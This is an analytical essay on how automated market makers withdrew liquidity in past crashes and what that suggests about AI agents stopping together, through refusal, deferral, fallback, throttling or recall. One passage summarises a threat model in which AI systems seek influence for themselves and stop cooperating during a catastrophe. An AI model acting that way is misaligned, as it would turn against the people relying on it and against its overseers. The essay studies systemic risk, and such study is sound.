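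Depth had been shrinking for an hour before that. From 9:30 to 9:45, the order book for the ten-year bond held about 20% of its average for that time of day. Some of this loss occurred around 9:34, when two purchases of 3,000 and 2,100 futures contracts used up many of the offers and traders did not fully replace them. An order book that depends on constant replenishment can empty this way even if nobody cancels an order.

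Trading never stopped. Volume during those 12 minutes was six to ten times the normal level, prices moved without gaps, and the trading venues did not have to cancel any trades. The volume is slightly misleading because the same firm was on both sides of about 15% of trading in the ten-year bond during the price rise, compared with under 6% on the staff's comparison days.

The staff could see what type of firm had placed each order, and two types dominated. Principal trading firms trade with their own money, almost entirely by computer. Bank dealers also use automation, but they trade more by hand and trade for customers. The two groups reduced their risk in different ways.

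| | Principal trading firms | Bank dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of orders | Cut sharply, the largest part of the fall in depth | Cut less, from a smaller starting point |
| Spread | Stayed tight | Widened significantly |
| Presence | Quoted both sides throughout | At times had few or no offers in the bond market |
| Share of bond depth at the best three prices as prices rose | About 80% | Under 15% |

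This looks like a clear counterexample to the idea that automated traders leave in a crisis while banks stay. The most automated group stayed and kept its spreads tight, while the banks briefly left one side of the market. The average spread in futures that day was only 1.2 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step the staff counted), compared with about 1.05 on calm days.

This episode is a weaker counterexample to the idea that automated firms cut their supply together than the trading firms' share of orders suggests. If a book shrinks from 100 orders to 20 and one group posts 80% of what is left, that group dominates the market with just 16 orders. Someone who wanted a small quantity of bonds that morning could buy them at a normal spread, but someone who wanted $100 million of ten-year bonds, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to go far beyond the best offer. If a sharp cut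 in service counts as withdrawal, the trading firms partly withdrew too.

The bank dealers' absence also looks less serious when their trades with customers are included. Much government bond trading happens directly between dealers and customers, outside the electronic order books. The New York Fed's *October 15 Dealer to Customer Analysis* found that the prices dealers gave customers on request generally stayed tight through the worst minutes, apart from a temporary widening. Dealers may have been protecting the customers they knew while avoiding anonymous traders.

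The trading firms' programs also behaved differently from one another. Some sold bonds as the price rose, as a market maker would. Others bought aggressively, and the staff found that these purchases mainly increased the firms' existing positions and so were unlikely to be hedges. The sales and purchases roughly cancelled out, so the firms' combined position hardly changed. That total doesn't show that some programs steadied the market while others drove it.

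Nobody knows for certain why prices turned at 9:39. Traders in the futures market could see only the ten best price levels on each side. As the price rose, it came within ten levels of some large offers that traders had posted earlier, and these became visible to everyone. The price of the 30-year future reversed at about that moment, although most of the offers never traded. This fits Cespa and Vives's argument that markets are more fragile when traders can't see who is ready to take the other side.

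Delays in the exchange's own computers may also have led firms to act alike. Near the start of the 12 minutes, a few firms cancelled a very large number of orders. Those orders were too far from the market price to matter directly, but the burst of messages slowed the processing of everyone else's orders. Some trading programs change their behaviour when such delays grow, so firms with entirely different strategies could have reacted to the same slowdown. The staff did not establish whether this affected prices.

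### 15 January 2015: the Swiss franc

From 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the franc from rising above a value of 1.20 per euro. On 15 January 2015 it abandoned this cap without warning. The franc rose extremely sharply for 20 minutes, lost a sizeable part of that gain over the next hour, and then settled about 10% above where it had started the day.

Unlike the two American episodes, this one had an obvious cause that permanently changed the asset's value. Any market maker, human or automated, had good reason to cancel its bids for euros immediately, so it is more useful to know who came back and at what price.

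In *Judgement Day*, Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018) used data from EBS Market, a leading electronic currency-trading platform, that identified which orders came from computers. They found that algorithmic traders withdrew liquidity and added volatility that carried no useful information about the franc's value, while human traders did the opposite. Of the four episodes, this one provides the clearest support for the view that automated traders withdraw under stress while human traders stay in the market.

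The detailed results, which Quantpedia's *How Algo Trading Reacts to Market Stress* quotes at length, are less one-sided. In the first 20 minutes, people supplied the liquidity for 50% of the euro–franc volume and took it for only 19%. But computers must have supplied the other half, some of it at extreme prices. Over the whole day, people bought euros and dollars as these fell against the franc, but they were not net buyers in the crucial first 20 minutes, so they helped to steady the market mostly after the worst had passed.

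Bank-run programs accounted for 61% of the volume that used up liquidity in those 20 minutes and for over three-quarters of the franc's rise. Banks run some of these programs for themselves and others for clients. *Judgment Day*, a later version of the study by Breedon, Chen and colleagues, singles out the client programs. The disruption therefore came partly from customers who wanted to get out and whose software traded at almost any price. Such software is more like the mutual fund's selling algorithm of 2010 than like a market maker that stops quoting.

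*Algos all go?*, a blog post by the same economists, does describe a fall in supply. Algorithms provided less liquidity than usual and at worse prices, and their contribution to efficient pricing dropped to nearly zero. Breedon and colleagues blame "commonalities in the way algorithms responded", which undermined the usual benefit of having many traders with different strategies. They don't identify the common element. It could have been a shared rule, but the shock was so large that different rules might have produced the same response.

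The disruption had essentially no effect on trading between the euro, the dollar and the yen. Breedon and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms' models were somewhat compartmentalised. A firm whose franc program hit a limit could apparently keep its yen program running. In May 2010, by contrast, trouble in one futures contract spread to hundreds of shares within minutes.

The journal version, *Judgment day* (2023), is more cautious. It concludes that algorithmic trading "appears to have contributed" to the deterioration. It also gives more credit to the Swiss National Bank, which stood aside at first and then played an important role, more through signalling than through trading. The bank's signals may have given traders an idea of where the price should settle, which market makers need before they can quote a narrow spread.

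### 10–11 October 2025: cryptocurrencies

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to about $105,000 within hours, and some smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. CoinGlass, a data company, counted over $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, the largest total on record.

That number is often used to sum up the whole event, but it measures liquidations, not withdrawal by market makers. In a liquidation, an exchange closes the losing position of a trader, usually a customer, who has borrowed to bet on a price. Exchanges publish liquidations as they happen, but nobody publishes a worldwide total of the bids that market makers cancelled.

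Prices on different exchanges are better evidence. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but stayed close to a dollar on some other venues. Ordinarily, an arbitrageur would buy the token on Binance and sell it elsewhere until the gap closed. The gap is strong evidence that buyers were missing from Binance, much as Menkveld and Yueshen describe for American shares in 2010. It can't show whether those buyers chose to leave, ran out of money on that exchange, or couldn't move their tokens quickly enough.

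Binance compensated customers who had used USDe and two other tokens as collateral between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC. It also argued that the tokens' fall could not have started the crash, because the wider market had reached its lowest point about 15 minutes earlier. Binance had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can check the order of events against public prices.

Crypto exchanges also have a rule that can push market makers out. If a liquidated trader's losses exceed both their collateral and the exchange's reserve fund, the exchange may close profitable positions on the other side to cover the shortfall. Several exchanges used this rule, known as auto-deleveraging, that night.

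Suppose a market maker has bought 100 coins at $10 and sold futures on 100 coins as a hedge. The price drops to $6, and the exchange closes the futures position at a profit of $400. The firm has broken even, but it no longer has a hedge. If the coin then falls to $4, the firm loses $200. A market maker that expects the exchange to close its hedge has a good reason to cancel its bids beforehand, and those cancellations make further liquidations more likely. Under this rule, forced liquidation and voluntary withdrawal can each cause the other.

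The table compares the four episodes. The last column lists what happened around the time of each recovery, but none of these events is certain to have caused it.

| Episode | Trigger | Who left or cut back | For how long | What brought them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US futures and shares, 6 May 2010 | A large automated sale in a volatile market | Bidders in the E-mini, then many firms that made markets in shares; possibly arbitrageurs | E-mini bids vanished over about five minutes; most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m. | A five-second pause in futures; shares recovered later |
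| US government bonds, 15 October 2014 | Weak retail sales, then no identifiable trigger | Trading firms cut order sizes; bank dealers widened spreads and at times made no offers | 12 minutes at the worst; depth stayed below average all day | Large offers became visible as prices turned |
| Swiss franc, 15 January 2015 | The end of the central bank's cap | Algorithmic traders, who supplied less at worse prices | Worst for 20 minutes; calmer after about 80 | A new price level, human traders and the central bank's signals |
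| Cryptocurrencies, 10–11 October 2025 | A tariff announcement, then forced liquidations | Buyers on some exchanges; how many were market makers is unclear | About 40 minutes for the tokens that Binance compensated | Unclear; forced selling eased and prices realigned |

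## What trading records show about machines under stress

Famous crashes are a biased sample because investigators rarely study sharp price moves during which market makers kept quoting. A history of crises therefore probably overstates how often automated traders withdraw. To get around this, several groups of economists have examined months of exchange records. They identify every stressful period by a fixed rule and compare what each kind of trader did then with what it did the rest of the time.

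Some studies of trading records found that algorithms withdraw from the market under stress, while others found that they support it. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in whose algorithms were studied, how long the stress lasted and how many securities it affected.

### One exchange, two answers

The National Stock Exchange of India suits this kind of research because it labels every algorithmic order and does not require traders to quote prices. It has allowed algorithmic trading only since 2008.

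In *Man vs. Machine*, Raman, Robe and Yadav (2020) divided May 2012 trading in 50 leading Indian shares into five-minute periods. They called a period extreme if volatility, the spread or the imbalance between buying and selling had been more than two standard deviations above normal for the past hour. Of about 63,000 periods, 347 qualified. In those periods, the algorithms' share of the liquidity supplied in completed trades fell from 32% to 25%.

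Breaking this down by type of trader changes the picture. (The percentages below are twice those in the paper, which counts both sides of every trade, so that each column adds up to 100% apart from rounding.)

| Who supplied the liquidity | Normal periods | Extreme periods |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, by algorithm | 21% | 12% |
| Institutions, by hand | 15% | 11% |
| Exchange members, by algorithm | 6% | 8% |
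| Exchange members, by hand | 16% | 17% |
| Individuals, by algorithm | 5% | 6% |
| Individuals, by hand | 37% | 47% |

The whole decline came from the algorithms of institutions such as mutual funds. Many of these programs presumably buy or sell large holdings in small pieces. When such a program stops bidding, the market loses a buyer but not a market maker. The exchange's members are the group most like market makers, and their algorithms supplied a larger share under stress than in normal times. But those same algorithms placed only 25% of new orders in extreme periods, down from 29%.

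A falling share also doesn't prove that the algorithms supplied less. If trading volume was 27% higher than usual in the extreme periods, the algorithms as a group supplied as much as before. Raman and colleagues measured supply only as a share of the total, so their results don't show whether the amount fell.

In *Do Proprietary Algorithmic Traders Withdraw Liquidity during Market Stress?* (2019), Nawn and Banerjee studied the same exchange in 2013 and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They reconstructed the order book of the 50 largest stocks every minute for a year and measured the depth that each group of traders offered near the best price. Algorithms trading for their owners' accounts offered more depth after a burst of volatility in a stock or an extreme price move. They also accounted for a larger share of the remaining bids in minutes when a price plunged. Traders without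 algorithms and algorithms that execute clients' orders both offered less depth under stress.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, programs executing investors' orders pulled back, while programs closer to market making did not. Different definitions of stress explain some of the remaining difference. Nawn and Banerjee looked at stress in single minutes. Raman and colleagues also found no withdrawal after only five minutes of stress, but the algorithms' share of supply was about 2 percentage points below normal after 15 or 30 minutes and 7 points below after an hour.

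The findings on human traders still differ. Individuals trading by hand supplied much more of the liquidity in 2012, whereas traders without algorithms reduced their depth in 2013. The timescale may also explain this difference, since a person can do little within a minute but can decide within an hour that a share has become cheap.

### Falls in one share and falls in many

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that when a single share made an extreme move, the fastest traders usually traded against it, for example by buying what slower traders were rushing to sell. But when several shares made extreme moves at once, the fastest traders used up more liquidity than they supplied.

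Under one of the study's definitions, a price move was extreme if it was among the largest 0.1% of ten-second changes. An American trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so the average share makes about two extreme moves a day. The finding is therefore about frequent small shocks, and we can't assume it holds for an event like the flash crash of May 2010. An earlier draft used Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*.

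Even on Nasdaq in those years, the answer depends on the time interval used. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that fast traders worsened extreme price moves measured over 1.5 seconds. Both results could be right if a firm sells in the first second and buys in the next nine.

Firms with a formal duty to quote behaved in a similar way. In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used 2013 records for 37 large French shares. They ran a statistical test for prices that trended downwards unusually fast relative to volatility and found 148 such falls, which on average lasted 9.5 minutes and cut the price by 1.35%. The designated market makers, all high-frequency traders, had agreed with the exchange to keep posting bids and offers in return for lower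 fees.

In the 121 falls that affected only one or a few shares, the designated market makers bought, as they were supposed to. Banks' market-making desks bought throughout the fall, while specialist high-frequency firms bought less consistently. In the 27 falls that were part of a broad drop, both groups switched to selling partway through, and slower traders bought instead.

All 27 of those falls happened on two days, 17 April and 3 September, so they are closer to two observations than to 27. The French government announced austerity measures on the morning of 17 April, but Bellia and colleagues know of no significant news behind the September falls.

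The market makers had good financial reasons to switch. The banks' desks lost about €2,800 in an average isolated fall, while the exchange's rebate for supplying liquidity during one was about €25. They could afford this, since designated market makers as a group made around €19 million before fees over the year, but they had little reason to accept larger losses on a day when everything was falling. Their contracts required them to quote on both sides for 95% of the session, which left them about 25 minutes a day, more than enough to sit out a typical fall. A firm that stayed could quote as wide a spread as it liked.

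Broad falls are much more dangerous to a market maker than isolated ones because gains in some shares no longer partly offset losses in others. Suppose a firm holds $1 million of each of ten shares, and each price has a daily standard deviation of 2%. If the prices move independently, the standard deviation of the whole holding is √10 × $20,000, or about $63,000. If they all move together, it is 10 × $20,000, or $200,000. The firm's risk has more than tripled without it buying anything, and it may now be over its limit in all ten shares.

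Market-wide stress doesn't always produce a larger withdrawal. Raman and colleagues found that algorithms trading Indian stocks cut their share of supply by 13% in response to the part of each stock's stress that came from the market as a whole, compared with 21% for stress of all kinds.

### The pandemic

The episodes selected in these studies lasted from a second or two to about an hour, but the turmoil of March 2020 went on for weeks and hit both shares and government bonds. *Market Liquidity in Treasury Futures Market During March 2020* (Gousgounis, Mixon and colleagues, 2025) uses confidential records of trading in ten-year US government bond futures, which identify most traders by name. The heavily automated principal trading firms reduced the liquidity they supplied as a share of total trading, while dealers raised theirs. The principal trading firms still supplied most of the liquidity.

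In a statistical model of how trading and spreads affected each other, the dealers' supply had no significant effect on spreads, so the model gives no evidence that the dealers rescued the market. Spreads narrowed when the trading firms supplied more, but only by about 0.005 standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation rise in supply. The spread was at its legal minimum in 94% of observations, so it could show little of either group's effect. A study of depth might have found much more, as one did for the same market in October 2014, when spreads stayed tight while the order book emptied.

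Indian evidence from the pandemic is less favourable to machines. Anirban Banerjee and a co-author found that algorithms trading for their owners' accounts reduced their share of the order book's depth, traded less often against the direction of the price and used more orders that take liquidity. They attribute the market's loss of liquidity to this withdrawal. The same kind of trader had added depth in 2013. The obvious difference is that a volatile minute in one share passes quickly, whereas in March 2020 nobody knew when the stress would end or how much further prices could fall.

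| Study | Stress examined | Measure of supply | What automated traders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desagre and colleagues | 1.5-second price moves | Net buying or selling | Fast traders made the moves worse |
| Brogaard and colleagues | Extreme moves, often over ten seconds | Liquidity supplied minus liquidity used | Supplied it in one-share moves, used it up in broader ones |
| Nawn and Banerjee | Volatile minutes | Depth near the best price | Owners' programs added depth, clients' programs cut it |
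| Bellia and colleagues | Falls of about ten minutes | Net buying or selling | Designated market makers bought in isolated falls and sold in broad ones |
| Raman and colleagues | An hour of abnormal conditions | Share of completed trades and new orders | Institutions' programs cut back most |
| Gousgounis and colleagues | March 2020 | Share of trades in which a group's standing order was filled | Trading firms' share fell but remained the largest |
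| Banerjee and a co-author | The pandemic crash | Share of depth | Owners' programs cut back |

Apart from the 1.5-second result, automated market makers mostly kept supplying liquidity when stress was brief and confined to one security, and cut back when it was long or widespread. The studies measure liquidity too differently to establish the size of the cutbacks. For example, a firm that halves its bids but has all of them filled would appear to be withdrawing in a study of depth, but supplying plenty of liquidity in a study of trades.

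### Shared rules or shared news?

None of this yet explains why firms withdraw at the same time. They may be following a common rule, or the news may be bad enough to trigger quite different rules at once.

Suppose ten firms quote a share. In market A, all ten stop quoting when daily volatility reaches 3%. In market B, the firms' limits are spaced evenly from 2.1% to 3.9%.

| Daily volatility | Firms gone in market A | Firms gone in market B |
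|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8% | 0 | 4 |
| 3.2% | 10 | 6 |
| 6% | 10 | 10 |

The two markets look identical on calm days and in crashes, and different only on moderately bad days. Records of famous crashes, including the Swiss franc's, are therefore nearly useless for telling them apart.

The Indian results do cover moderate stress. The algorithms' gradual withdrawal over an hour looks more like market B, but it is an average over 50 shares and hundreds of periods. Such averaging would make the withdrawal look gradual even if the algorithms shared a sharp threshold.

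In India, institutions trading by algorithm cut their share of supply by nine percentage points in extreme periods, while institutions trading by hand cut theirs by four. Both groups faced the same news, so news alone can't explain the gap. But the gap doesn't show that the algorithms share a rule, because they may do a different job from the human traders.

Raman and colleagues suggest that algorithms withdraw because they lose their edge in confusing conditions. In normal periods, prices moved in favour of the algorithms' trades over the next 15 minutes and slightly against the manual ones. In extreme periods, this reversed. The reversal is weak evidence, because the gap between the two groups in extreme periods has a t-statistic of only about 1.2 and could easily be chance.

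Anagnostidis and Fontaine, in *Liquidity commonality and high frequency trading*, come closest to separating the effects of trading rules from the effects of news. They used records of 33 French shares over 253 days in 2015. For each type of trader, they calculated how much of the variation in one share's liquidity could be predicted from the liquidity that the same type offered in other shares. They first removed the effects of the share's volatility and the market's overall return, which removes some of the effect of shared news.

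For the spread, the figure was 26% for designated market makers, 12% for other high-frequency traders and 7% for slower traders. All three groups' trading costs moved together more on the most volatile days. Anagnostidis and Fontaine think part of the difference comes from the rules in the designated market makers' common contracts and from the way firms manage their holdings across many shares.

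The most revealing test concerns economic statistics released at 2:30 p.m. One minute before the release, designated market makers sharply widened their spreads across many shares at once. Other fast traders did so to a lesser degree, and slower traders' best quotes hardly changed, though slower traders had raised their prices for larger orders a minute earlier. No news had come out yet, but everyone could see the release schedule.

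This is good evidence of a common rule, in the sense that the same input made many programs act alike. The firms could have arrived at that rule without copying each other or buying the same software, since each could have learned separately that anyone who leaves a narrow quote in place as a number comes out will lose money to whoever reads the number first.

The records also don't identify individual firms. If one large firm uses a single program to quote all 33 shares, its spreads will move together across those shares even if no other firm behaves the same way. The 26% could therefore reflect a few big firms rather than many similar ones.

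Researchers can also hold news constant by studying a change that reaches different markets at different times. Anagnostidis and Fontaine cite two studies of Chi-X, a trading venue that entered twelve European markets in stages. Its arrival increased high-frequency trading, and the liquidity of different shares then moved together more. Both studies attribute this to the ability of fast programs to watch many prices at once. If so, automation strengthens the effect of shared news by spreading information faster, even when the programs have no rule in common.

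Firms can also leave together because they hold similar positions. Kozhan, Raman and Yadav, in *Correlated Portfolio Inventory Risk of Liquidity Providers*, tracked individual accounts on the Indian exchange from April to June 2006, before it allowed algorithmic trading. Voluntary liquidity providers considered their whole portfolio when trading each stock, so one that already owned many bank shares was more willing to sell another bank's shares than to buy them. The market can cope when some providers are overloaded and others have room to take on more, but no provider has room if they have all bought the same things.

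Extreme price moves were more likely when these holdings were large and similar across providers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the size of the holdings multiplied the odds of an extreme move by 14 on one measure but raised them by only 44% on another, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Firms can exit together in this way without sharing software or reacting to the same news, and an inspector who compared their rules would miss it.

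There is similar evidence from the Toronto Stock Exchange, where Anand and Venkataraman (2016), in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making*, found that market makers scaled back in unison when conditions were unfavourable, both within and across shares. They took part more, and earned more, when a share was volatile, so volatility alone didn't drive them away. It is unclear how many of them were machines, because Kozhan and colleagues say that algorithmic trading was not allowed in the period studied, while Bellia and colleagues describe the same traders as high-frequency.

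These studies show that different kinds of trader respond differently to the same news, and that traders of one kind often respond alike. It is still unknown whether traders of one kind would respond less alike if their software were less similar. A convincing test would need records that name each firm and show which of its limits tripped, which none of these studies had. With such records, researchers could compare firms that use the same risk software with firms that don't, on the same moderately bad day, or observe what happens when only some firms have to change a limit.

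### Did people do better?

The share of liquidity supplied by individuals trading by hand rose from 37% to 47% in India's extreme periods in 2012. In an earlier draft of *Man vs. Machine*, Raman, Robe and Yadav (2015) also describe their research on American energy futures, where electronic market makers traded less with customers under stress. The exchange's earlier pit traders had traded more with customers at such times. They suggest that reputation explains the difference, because a pit trader who refused to deal in a crisis had to face the same people the next morning, while someone trading through an anonymous account does not. If so, putting a person behind the anonymous account would not restore the pit traders' behaviour.

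Human market makers have a poor record elsewhere. In May 2006, when all the Indian exchange's members traded by hand, their share of supply fell from 26% to 24% under stress. In 2012, the members' algorithms increased their share under stress. Raman and colleagues also point out that floor traders in New York and dealers on Nasdaq withdrew from the market on 19 October 1987, the worst day in the American stock market's history.

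The French results suggest that being able to hold shares for longer may matter more than being human. Bellia and colleagues looked for moments when selling was as heavy as in their 148 falls but the price did not fall in the same way. In those moments, slower traders had bought far more than they did during the falls. The French regulator classifies traders by how quickly they cancel orders, so "slower" traders include institutions that use ordinary software as well as people. Both can buy a share because it looks cheap and keep it for weeks. A market maker that must sell the share within minutes can't do that, whether a person or a program makes its decisions.

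## The argument from market makers to AI agents, premise by premise

The trading record cannot show directly what AI agents will do. It can only support an argument by analogy, which has six premises:

1. Automated suppliers of a service stop or sharply cut back under stress.
2. Many of them do so at the same time.
3. AI agents share models, training and rules, even when they do different jobs.
4. What they share also determines when they stop.
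5. At that moment, the people who rely on them have no adequate substitute.
6. The stopping makes the stress worse.

If all six premises are true, a disturbance that each organisation could have handled alone may interrupt many services at once. Market history partly supports the first two and gives examples of the last two. It provides no evidence about whether a hospital's agent and a bank's agent would stop together because they run on the same language model.

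### Who has made versions of it

An early version of this argument appears in *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He described a future society that could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". A war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions they were not trained for. Their failures add to the disturbance, which causes more systems to fail. He expected frightened people to make it worse.

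Christiano's systems mostly do the wrong thing, whereas a market maker that withdraws does nothing. Some of them also seek influence for themselves, and stop cooperating once a catastrophe makes that the better strategy. The argument about withdrawal doesn't need this assumption. (Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened. In the comments, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.)

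Economists and regulators have mostly worried about finance. Gensler and Bailey (2020) warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that broad use of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected. Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, explained the uniformity by saying that few people can build these models and those who can tend to have similar backgrounds (quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis*, 2023). Regulation could add to the uniformity by steering firms towards similar models. While at the SEC, Gensler also warned about reliance on a handful of foundation models, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where he had taught.

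*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) presents the version closest to market withdrawal. In its model, financial institutions hit by a shock must decide whether to run or stay, and the more of them use AI, the more easily a crisis starts, partly because AI processes information well and quickly. Each institution also has more reason to run if it expects the others to, so the agents can cause a crisis without making any mistakes. This is a very different worry from Christiano's, in which systems fail because they meet conditions they can't handle.

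Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system. They point out that a flaw in a widely used model could make many institutions fail at the same time. They also describe withdrawal by users, who discover a flaw and rush to abandon the AI and the investments they made on its advice. They are less worried by the market precedent of flash crashes, which have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. However, AI could bring similar speed to other parts of finance.

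Outside finance, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, calls part of the problem "monoculture collapse", which happens when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). That paper covers only agents under one organisation's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, extends the analysis to agents from different organisations, whose interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

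Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, give a formula for systemic risk in financial markets that shows how some of the premises depend on one another. The formula multiplies the share of AI adoption, the correlation between the AI systems' signals, and the strength of the feedback from predictions to the outcomes they predict, then divides the product by a term that also depends on adoption. If the signals are uncorrelated or there is no feedback, the measure is zero, however widely traders use AI.

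### How an AI agent can withdraw

An AI agent can withdraw in at least five ways, and its user may not be able to tell which has occurred. The triggers in the table are hypothetical.

| Form of withdrawal | What the user gets | The common rule | A trigger that could reach many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses | No answer | Training about which requests to decline | After a chemical leak, thousands of people ask about toxic gases |
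| The agent defers to a person | A wait | A minimum level of confidence | A new illness with unfamiliar symptoms |
| A weaker model takes over | A poorer answer | A rule for routing requests when demand is high or a topic is sensitive | A sudden rise in demand |
| The provider throttles the agent or cuts it off | Slow service or none | The provider's usage limits or terms of service | A shortage of computing capacity |
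| The provider recalls the model after finding a flaw | An older version or none | One decision that covers every copy | A security hole |

The fallback to a weaker model is the easiest to miss, because the service still seems to work. It resembles the government bond market in October 2014, when trading firms kept their spreads tight but cut the size of their orders. Users may notice no difference unless they have a difficult question, in which case they have effectively lost the service.

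A recall would probably be the most abrupt kind of withdrawal. Cecchetti and colleagues note that a court ruling, for example about training data, might also make a provider's model unusable. All the agents running on that model would stop on the same day, even if they had never behaved alike in any test. Restarting them could take much longer. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024, people had to repair them by hand.

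### 1. Automated suppliers stop under stress

Market makers withdraw to avoid losing their own money. An AI agent has no money to lose, so it seems to lack the motive the comparison depends on.

A market-making program, like an AI agent, has no money of its own. Its owners do, and they wrote its limits. The companies that build and use AI agents also have reasons to write rules for when an agent should stop, because they have to worry about lawsuits, refunds and their reputations.

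A simple calculation shows what such a rule might look like. Suppose a wrong decision costs the company L and handing the case to a person costs c. If the agent is right with probability p, letting it decide costs (1 − p)L on average. The company should want it to defer when this is more than c, which means when

p < 1 − c/L.

If a mistake costs $1,000 and a handover costs $20, the agent should defer whenever it is less than 98% confident (assuming its confidence is accurate). If an emergency overwhelms the staff, so that each handover causes a long delay and costs $200, the best threshold falls to 80%. An agent with a fixed threshold would still defer every case below 98%, when the staff have the least time to deal with them.

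Suppliers of AI agents could have less reason to keep operating under stress than market makers, who can charge more for staying when others leave. If a hospital pays a fixed fee for an agent to sort referrals, the supplier gets no similar reward for keeping it running in a crisis.

### 2. They stop together

People also withdraw together, as floor traders and dealers did on the worst day of the 1987 crash. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recall that the terrorism insurance market collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this collapse froze construction and grounded aviation. If the people whom AI agents replace would have withdrawn anyway, automation has not made things worse.

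World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* replies that humans are more varied than AI systems, so they can be a steadying influence when something unforeseen happens. That is plausible for people in general, but the insurers of 2001 were evidently not varied enough to have that effect. People in one profession often face the same losses and learn the same habits. The useful comparison is therefore between a group of agents and the particular people who used to do their work, and in some professions the agents might well be more varied.

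AI may have a bigger effect on how many kinds of service stop at once. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover, this did not affect whether doctors went to work. If an insurer, a hospital and a help desk all use the same model, a single fault could interrupt all three, even though their human staff would have had very little in common.

### 3. AI agents share models, training and rules

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on just three foundation model providers. (Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in people taking these risks seriously.)

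This much concentration doesn't mean that nearly all agents would fail together. Suppose the three providers have equal shares of that 80%, or about 27% each. A fault at one would reach roughly a quarter of deployments, and two random deployments would have the same provider only about 21% of the time. If the shares were 50%, 20% and 10%, a fault at the largest provider would reach half of all deployments, and a random pair would have the same provider about 30% of the time. Losing a quarter to a half of all agents at once would be extremely disruptive, but users of the other providers could carry on, at least at first.

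Agents with the same provider can also differ a great deal, depending on the model version and what their builders have added. Agents can be alike even when their providers differ, because Gensler's points about developers with similar backgrounds and about regulation apply across companies. If a health regulator told every hospital to make its agents defer below 95% confidence, the agents would share a rule whichever model they used.

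### 4. What they share determines when they stop

The premise that similar AI systems will stop at the same time has the least support. Most versions of the argument establish that the systems are similar and then assume this premise. Researchers have begun to measure how similarly models behave, but two agents that usually give the same answer may still stop under different conditions. For example, two hospitals' agents could agree on every diagnosis, while one defers below 90% confidence and the other below 70%.

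Different confidence thresholds for deferring, like market makers' different volatility limits, help only when a shock is moderate. If an unfamiliar illness lowers both agents' confidence from 97% to 80%, the agent with the higher threshold defers and the other carries on. If confidence falls to 60%, both defer. If both confidence scores come from the same model, they will tend to drop together.

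How convincing the premise is depends on the form of withdrawal:

- **Recall and throttling.** One company decides for everyone who uses the model, so the stopping is joint almost by definition. Providers can soften this by withdrawing a model gradually or giving priority to essential users.
- **Refusal.** The provider's training largely determines what the model declines, and customers can only partly change it with instructions. Joint refusal is quite likely if the same kind of request arrives everywhere.
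- **Deferral and fallback.** Customers often set these rules themselves, so they can differ. Whether they do in practice depends on how many customers keep the default settings.

The argument is therefore strongest for model recalls, which least resemble the market cases. When a provider recalls a model, its customers will lose service together, and this is clear without the history of flash crashes. The comparison with market makers is most useful for deferral, where many separate organisations each adopt a reasonable rule and nobody checks the rules' combined effect.

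### 5. Users have no substitute

An invented example shows how this could happen. Forty hospitals use AI agents to decide how urgently patients need care. Each agent handles 1,000 cases an hour and defers the doubtful ones to staff, who can review 100 an hour. Normally 50 cases an hour are doubtful, so the staff work at half capacity.

Then an illness with unfamiliar symptoms appears, and deferrals rise to 600 an hour. If this happens at one hospital, it has 500 more cases an hour than its staff can review. The other 39 hospitals can cover these because they have spare capacity for 39 × 50 = 1,950 an hour. The hospitals could also cope with surges at three sites at once, but not at four. If deferrals rise everywhere, no hospital has spare staff to help the others.

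| | Ordinary hour | Surge at one hospital | Surge at all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that agents defer | 2,000 | 2,550 | 24,000 |
| Cases that staff can review | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cases left over after hospitals share staff | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |

After three hours of a general surge, each hospital has a queue of 1,500 cases, and a newly deferred patient would wait 15 hours. If deferrals then return to normal, staff can clear only 50 old cases an hour on top of the new ones, so the queue takes another 30 hours to disappear.

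Each hospital could have tested its agent carefully and found nothing wrong, because in a test with one hospital, the agent passes cases it can't handle to a person, and the neighbouring hospitals have staff to spare.

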